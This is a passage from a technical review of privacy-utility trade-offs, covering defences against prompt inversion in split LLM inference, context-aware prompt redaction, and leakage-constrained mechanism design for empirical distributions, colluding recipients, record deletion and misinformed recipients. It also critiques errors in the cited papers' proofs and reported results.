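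However, the constant can be small. If the next token is a yes or no that the prompt determines, and both answers are equally common, I(X;Y) is 1 bit, while the prompt may contain hundreds of bits. Releasing the answer itself would meet the bound, but a user who could compute the answer would not need to ask the model.

Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, prove the inequality between useful information and leakage for split inference, in which the user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to a server that runs the rest. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, for standard models with smooth components, different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Unprotected activations therefore determine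 the prompt, so they are not private even though they look nothing like text.

The defence inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, after each of the first four layers. An adapter that only adds a small correction to the activations would not help, because Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that the change is reversible and so preserves all the information. Their adapters instead squeeze the 4,096 numbers that represent each token in LLaMA-2-7B, one of the models tested, through as few as 256. During training, an attacking network q tries to guess each token x_j from its activation z_j, while the adapters minimise

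λ·E[Σ log q(x_j|z_j)] + (1 − λ) × log-loss for the next token.

The attacker maximises the first term, and the weight λ sets the balance between privacy and utility. (The paper's combined objective has the sign of the first term reversed, but its training procedure uses this version.)

### What the training objective controls

The first term stands in for I(X;Z), which is too hard to calculate. Noorbakhsh and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on leakage, using a method from *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020). The method compares how well q predicts a prompt from its own activations and from those of other prompts. Cheng and colleagues prove that the difference is an upper bound if q is closer to the true joint distribution than to one in which prompts and activations are independent. Noorbakhsh and colleagues claim the bound holds for every q, which cannot be right, since a q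 that ignores the activations gives a difference of zero even when the activations leak information.

Training also drops the comparison with other prompts. The remaining term plus the entropy of X is a lower bound on the leakage, and it falls below the true leakage by the amount the attacker falls short of the best possible attacker. Adapters can therefore lower this term by making the attacker they train against perform worse, without removing any information.

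Scoring each token separately can also miss leakage about the whole prompt. If a prompt consists of two independent fair bits and an activation reveals only whether they are equal, the activation carries no information about either bit alone but one bit about the pair. This contradicts the paper's lemma that the leakage about the whole prompt never exceeds the sum of the leakages about its tokens.

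The narrow layer does not guarantee much privacy either. Its 256 numbers can hold 4,096 bits at 16 bits each, while identifying one token in LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits. The argument for the defence therefore depends on how well actual attackers do against it.

### Measured results of the defence

The fairest test uses an attacker trained from scratch on the protected activations. The table gives the share of tokens that attackers recovered from LLaMA-2-7B with 256 numbers per token and λ = 0.5. Utility is measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better.

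| | Airline reviews | Medical questions | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery without defence, fresh attacker | 92.4% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
| Recovery with adapters, attacker from training | 50.8% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Recovery with adapters, fresh attacker | 63.4% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Recovery with light Laplace noise, fresh attacker | 64.9% | 61.1% | 85.8% |
| Perplexity without defence | 33.7 | 25.9 | 7.8 |
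| Perplexity with adapters | 90.1 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Perplexity with light Laplace noise | 75.2 | 31.5 | 17.4 |

The paper's comparison with other defences is labelled as using the fresh attacker, but its figures for the adapters are the lower ones from the attacker used in training. With the correct figures, the adapters are clearly better than light noise on legal cases. On airline reviews, the adapters have about the same recovery as light noise and worse perplexity. On medical questions, they have lower recovery but higher perplexity. The noise results come from a separate comparison in which undefended recovery was two to four points lower, so small differences mean little. The adapters add 5.6% to 8.4% to the response time.

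Noorbakhsh and colleagues also report that the defence protects sensitive tokens more than common ones. With 512 numbers per token, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces recovery of sensitive tokens from 85–89% to 54–58%, while recovery of common ones stays at 88% or above. But they classify every token as sensitive unless it is on a list of 118 common words and punctuation marks. In one example, they count "Gangrene" as protected although the attacker recovers it as "gangrene".

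### When only part of the prompt is private

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, reviewed 31 papers on prompt privacy and found that more than half protect the whole prompt or its embedding. They argue that what is private depends on context. The defences they reviewed remove or mask details, add noise with a differential privacy guarantee, compute on encrypted data, or try to judge from context what is appropriate to share.

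If only an attribute S of the prompt is private, the log-loss inequality gives

I(S;Z) + utility loss ≥ I(S;Y),

and the constant is zero whenever the answer is independent of S. Suppose a user mentions their diabetes while asking for a table in a different format. If the condition is unrelated to the table, deleting the mention brings both losses to zero. The whole-prompt bound still holds, because the provider learns what is in the table, but the user doesn't mind that. If the user asks what to eat for breakfast, the condition affects the answer and the constant is positive.

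*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference. They took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and had a separate model score the answers. Removing financial details from requests for information raised the average score by 0.56, and removing health details from practical tasks raised it by 0.19. These gains count against the assumption that every unprotected prompt is optimal. Removing details of personal relationships from practical tasks, however, lowered the score by 14.25. The 1,920 statements cover 42 combinations of task and attribute, so some of these averages may rest on few cases.

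Replacing a detail with a false one can be worse than deleting it. For health details in practical tasks, deletion scored 14.04 points higher than replacement, because the model based its answer on the invented condition when given one. In personal conversations, replacement scored 1.64 points higher, since the model could still respond with sympathy.

In practice, software also has to find the private statements. Liu and colleagues trained a small model that runs on the user's device, finds these statements, edits the prompt, and puts the withheld details back into the answer. In its stricter mode, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still reached the provider. That figure doesn't include what the provider could infer from the rest of the prompt. For example, deleting "I am a student" hides very little if the prompt still includes a question about exam revision.

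Putting details back locally works because the user already knows them. The attribute inequality assumes a recipient who sees only Z, so it does not limit what a user can do with both Z and S. The simplest scheme in *SharedRequest* (2026) therefore sends the real prompt along with decoys that contain other plausible attributes, and keeps only the answer to the real one. Suppose there are eight equally likely medical conditions, and the user asks for breakfast advice for each in random order. The provider learns nothing about which condition is real, the answer is as good as before, and the user pays for eight queries instead of one. With three random decoys instead of seven, the cost halves, but the provider learns 1 of the 3 bits that identify the condition.

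## Unknown distributions, repeated releases and different adversaries

The constrained problem assumes that the holder knows the joint distribution of S and Y, makes only one release, and knows what the recipient believes before seeing it. In practice, holders estimate distributions from samples, answer many requests, and can only guess at a recipient's beliefs. A mechanism that is optimal under these assumptions can therefore leak more than its bound allows.

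### Designing from a sample

Suppose a private bit is also the useful data, and half the people in a sample have a 1. No release may multiply the probability of either value by more than 1.5, a pointwise limit of 0.58 bits. The best mechanism for these frequencies is the two-coin rule, which gives the true answer 75% of the time. Each report has probability ½, so the factor is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. But if only 40% of the population has a 1, a report of 1 has probability 0.45 and the factor is 0.75/0.45 = 1.67, which exceeds the limit.

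Optimising on the sample makes this kind of failure likely. For many utility measures, the best mechanism reaches the limit on every release. The factor for release z is the largest P(z|s) divided by P(z), and a change in the distribution of S affects only P(z). The values of P(z) add up to 1, so if the true distribution makes one release more common than the sample suggested, it makes another rarer, and the rarer release's factor then exceeds the limit.

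Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions*, impose the limit under every distribution close to the sample frequencies. Their uncertainty set contains all distributions whose absolute differences from those frequencies add up to at most β. With m independent samples of a variable with N values, the set misses the true distribution with probability at most δ if

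β = √((2/m) × ln[(2^N − 2)/δ]).

Within this set, a total probability of at most β/2 can move from some private values to others, so P(z) can fall by at most β/2 times the largest P(z|s). A mechanism with a limit of c on the sample frequencies therefore has a limit of at most c/(1 − cβ/2) on the true distribution, provided that cβ is below 2. A holder who needs a limit of c on the true distribution can apply the stricter limit c/(1 + cβ/2) to the sample frequencies.

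That method can add more noise than necessary. Grosse and colleagues derive the exact optimum for a single bit. The table shows the results of their formula for the example, with δ set to one in a billion.

| Sample size | Range for the true share of 1s | Chance of a true answer | Information about a fair bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sample | 0–100% | 60.0% | 0.03 bits |
| 100 | 17–83% | 62.6% | 0.05 bits |
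| 1,000 | 40–60% | 69.1% | 0.11 bits |
| 10,000 | 47–53% | 72.8% | 0.16 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 49.7–50.3% | 74.8% | 0.19 bits |
| Known distribution | 50% | 75.0% | 0.19 bits |

The first row is randomised response under local differential privacy, and a hundred samples improve on it only slightly. The number of samples needed also grows with the number of private values. With 20 values and the same δ, it takes about 15,600 samples to keep the true limit below 6 when the limit on the sample is 5.

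Grosse and colleagues tested the approach by adding Laplace noise to income and sex in US census data. At the same ε, the noisy data carried more information about the true values than under local differential privacy. This advantage grew with sample size, but it shrinks when one value is rare. If the values are −1 and 1 and the leakage limit is a factor of 2, local differential privacy needs a noise scale of 2.89. When 30% of the sample has the rarer value, their formula allows a scale of 2.05 with 1,000 samples and 1.74 with 10,000. When 5% of people have it, even knowing the distribution exactly lowers the scale only to 2.68.

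The δ here is the probability of drawing a misleading sample. When that happens, the limit can fail for everyone whose data go through the mechanism. The census test also estimated the frequencies from the same records it then released, so the noise level depended on private data. The leakage calculation leaves out what a recipient could learn from the noise level. Estimating from public data or from a separate part of the database avoids this problem.

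### Several recipients who may collude

Suppose the holder of a fair private bit sends a copy to each of two recipients, applying the two-coin rule separately to each copy. One copy leaks 0.189 bits. If the recipients compare copies, the copies match 62.5% of the time, and a matching answer is right 90% of the time. Copies that differ give no information about the bit. Together, the two copies leak 0.332 bits. With nine copies, a majority vote is right 95% of the time.

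Joint leakage can also exceed the sum of the individual leakages. For example, one recipient might receive the result of a fair coin toss, and the other the private bit, flipped if the coin landed heads. The two releases together reveal the bit, although neither reveals anything about it alone.

Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion*, study a holder who answers requests one at a time without knowing what will come next. The whole database is private. For request k, the holder minimises the utility loss subject to two limits:

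I(S;Z_k) ≤ ε_k and I(S;Z_1,…,Z_k) ≤ κ_k.

The first limits what recipient k learns alone, and the second limits what someone with every release so far would learn. The joint limit κ_k must not decrease from one request to the next. The mechanism takes both the database and the earlier releases as input, so it can coordinate new noise with old.

If a later recipient makes the same request with the same individual limit, sending the earlier release again is optimal. The later problem has an extra constraint, so its solution cannot be better than the first, and an exact copy adds no joint leakage.

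Coordination also helps when the second recipient is entitled to a more accurate answer. Suppose the first copy is wrong 25% of the time and the second may be wrong 11% of the time. With independent noise, the two copies jointly leak 0.58 bits. The holder can instead make the second copy wrong 2.6% of the time when the first is right, and 36% of the time when the first is wrong. The second copy's overall error rate is still 11%, but colluders who have it learn nothing more from the first copy, and the joint leakage falls to 0.50 bits.

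To find such mechanisms in general, Taylor and colleagues assign a weight to each of the two leakages and extend the alternating method used for rate-distortion problems. They again search for weights that keep the leakages within their limits. In one small test with large weights, the new release depended more on the earlier release than on the database. When utility is measured by average distortion, the method finds the best answer to each request. When it is measured by mutual information, the method may stop at a local optimum, so they run it from several random starting points.

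Choosing the best answer to each request separately may not give the best result for the whole sequence. Suppose a database holds two independent fair bits and the joint leakage limit stays at 1 bit. If the first recipient asks for the first bit and gets it exactly, the holder can tell a second recipient nothing about the other bit.

### Deleting a record that others give away

Data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people ask for their data to be deleted, but the remaining data may still reveal what the deleted record contained. *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* (Massny, Bitar and colleagues, 2026) works out which other records the holder should blank. The deleted record is S, and the remaining records form a Markov chain after it. The holder decides separately for each record whether to publish or blank it, and wants to publish as many as possible.

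Suppose a diary has a 1 for each day someone visited a clinic and a 0 for every other day. With the probabilities from the paper's numerical example, the chance of a visit is 20% if there was one the day before and 1% if there wasn't. The person has one day's entry deleted, and ten later entries remain. The diary's holder requires that no release be more than 1.5 times as probable under one value of the deleted entry as under the other.

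A visit on the next day is 20 times as likely if there was also one on the deleted day, so the holder can never show it. Showing that there was no visit on the next day changes the odds of a visit on the deleted day by a factor of only 1.24, which is allowed. But if the holder blanked only visits, every blank would reveal a visit, so the holder must also blank some days without visits.

The holder could blank the first three days. By the fourth day, seeing a visit changes the odds by a factor of only 1.11, so the holder can publish the other seven days. The optimal mechanism keeps 82% of the days on average, compared with 70% for this approach. It blanks every visit in the first four days and publishes everything from the fifth day on. When there is no visit on the first, second, third or fourth day, it blanks that day with probability 81%, 52%, 32% or 10% respectively.

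The general solution relies on the Markov chain. Once one day is visible, later days add nothing about the deleted one, so the holder only has to check releases up to the first visible day. Let c_t limit how much more probable the releases from day t onwards may be after a visit on day t − 1 than after no visit. In the example c_1 = 1.5, and the share of days without a visit to blank on day t is

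c_{t+1}/G(c_t), where G(c) = (0.99c − 0.8)/(0.2 − 0.01c).

A smaller c_{t+1} lets the holder show more of day t but restricts every later day. Once c_t reaches 20, the remaining limits can stay there. Each choice affects the future only through the next limit, so the holder can work backwards from the last day. In the example, the best limits are 1.5, 2.99, 6.61, 13.7 and 20. Massny and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best mechanism among those that treat each record separately.

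All days count equally in the 82% figure, but the days kept from the first four are all days without a visit, so the record is biased for anyone studying repeat visits. The theorem also covers only two-valued records and assumes that the holder knows the transition probabilities, which would usually have to be estimated from a sample.

### A recipient with wrong beliefs

Duan and colleagues assume that the recipient knows the mechanism but has a biased joint distribution P̂ of S and Y. As before, wrong beliefs add a divergence to the average log-loss, which after the release is

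H(S|Z) + the average of D(P(S|Z)‖P̂(S|Z)).

Leakage, the fall in log-loss, can now be negative because a release can mislead.

In the film example, the two-coin rule leaks 0.066 bits about party to a service that knows ratings match party 80% of the time. A service that believes the figure is 95% gains only 0.047 bits. If the service believes the figure is 20%, the two-coin report worsens its predictions by 0.20 bits and the true rating worsens them by 0.92 bits, so minimising leakage to this service means publishing the true rating. If the service later corrects its mistake, it can reinterpret the old ratings and gain the full 0.278 bits.

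Leakage can also overstate how dangerous a badly informed recipient is. Suppose the service starts out 90% sure that every viewer belongs to party 1, although the parties are equally common. The noisy report lowers its log-loss by 0.11 bits, more than for the well-informed service, but its remaining loss is 1.63 bits, compared with 0.93 for the well-informed service. Duan and colleagues therefore compare recipients by their loss after the release.

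This leakage is a difference of two convex functions. They replace the second function with its tangent at the current mechanism, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat until the mechanism stops changing. The result may be only a local optimum, although they give a condition on the bias under which the original problem is convex. For a holder who doesn't know the bias, they assume a distribution over possible biases and maximise a lower bound on the recipient's average loss.

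In a test on census records of 48,842 people, the method hid income while releasing age group, gender and education with some entries erased. Leakage fell as the errors in the recipient's beliefs grew, and it became negative at high distortion when those errors were large enough. This reduction in leakage lasts only while the recipient remains misinformed.

### A recipient who lacks information

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms*, take a more cautious approach. A database holds n records X_1, …, X_n, and the recipient may have any beliefs about them, including beliefs about how they are correlated, as long as the entropy H(X) is at least b. The leakage is the worst case over records and beliefs:

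L(b) = max I(X_i;Z) over all i and all beliefs with H(X) ≥ b.

The primal problem minimises L(b) subject to a limit on average distortion. The dual problem minimises average distortion subject to a limit on L(b), so it is the constrained problem with a worst-case recipient. In both problems, the true distribution determines the distortion.

To find the worst beliefs for a given mechanism, Wu and colleagues' algorithm alternates between the beliefs about one record and the beliefs about how the others depend on it. Maximising leakage over the beliefs about the one record is easy because leakage is concave in them, but it is convex in the beliefs about dependence, so that step is hard and can have many local maxima. For the primal and dual problems, a further loop alternates between finding the worst beliefs and improving the mechanism against them. Wu and colleagues claim convergence to a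 stationary point in both problems, and that the worst-case leakage in the primal problem never rises between iterations.

A two-record example contradicts the claim about leakage. Suppose a database holds two bits, and a mechanism reports whether their sum is odd, with an average error of at most 25% over the four equally likely databases. The procedure starts with a mechanism that is wrong 25% of the time for every database, so the worst-case leakage is 0.189 bits. One worst-case recipient knows that the second bit is 0 and is completely unsure of the first. The best mechanism against this recipient is wrong half the time when the second bit is 0 and never wrong when it is 1. But a recipient who knows that the second bit is 1 then learns the first bit exactly, so the worst-case leakage rises to 1 bit. The next update reverses the two error rates, and the procedure can continue switching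 between them forever. Keeping every worst case found so far, and minimising the largest leakage over all of them, would avoid this switching.

The numerical tests mostly use the same odd-or-even question with four to six records. Wu and colleagues report that leakage falls as b rises. With an error rate of 30% and b = 0, they report 0.0931 nats for four records and less for larger databases. But a yes-or-no answer with 30% errors can carry at most 0.0823 nats, and a recipient who knows all the other records gets exactly that much, whatever the size of the database.

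The entropy requirement also reduces leakage less than their curves suggest. Suppose a recipient knows only whether the sum of the other n − 1 bits is odd. The recipient's beliefs then have n − 1 bits of entropy out of a possible n, but the release still reveals as much about the remaining bit as it would to someone who knew all the others. The true leakage therefore stays at 0.0823 nats until b exceeds n − 1 bits. Most of the reported fall comes from the algorithm missing the beliefs under which leakage is highest. This is a serious weakness in a privacy audit, because a local maximum can only understate the leakage.

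They also report lower distortion than under differential privacy, but they set its parameter ε equal to the mutual information in nats. At ε = 0.082, a differentially private answer must be wrong at least 48% of the time. The 30% rule is itself differentially private with ε = 0.85, so the apparent advantage comes from equating two different units.

### Which repairs keep the problem convex

The table assumes that utility loss is average distortion or, for deletion, the share of blanked records.

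| Repair | Convex in the mechanism? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise limit for all distributions near a sample | Yes, and a linear program | Every constraint is linear |
| Individual and joint limits for several recipients | Yes | Both leakages are convex |
| Separate decisions on which correlated records to blank | No | The probability of a run of blanks multiplies the separate choices |
| Recipient with known wrong beliefs | Not in general | Leakage is a difference of convex functions |
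| Recipient with bounded knowledge | Yes, but finding the worst beliefs is not a convex problem | The largest of several convex functions is convex |

The first two problems also become non-convex when utility is measured by mutual information. In Grosse and colleagues' design problem, which they describe as a convex program, the holder then has to search the corners of the feasible set, as with staircase mechanisms. In the last row, the maximum over beliefs preserves the convexity of the leakage constraint, although Wu and colleagues describe the constraint as non-convex because of that maximum. A reliable way to find the worst beliefs would therefore be enough to solve the design problem. For deletion, working backwards through the chain finds the optimum even though the problem is not convex.
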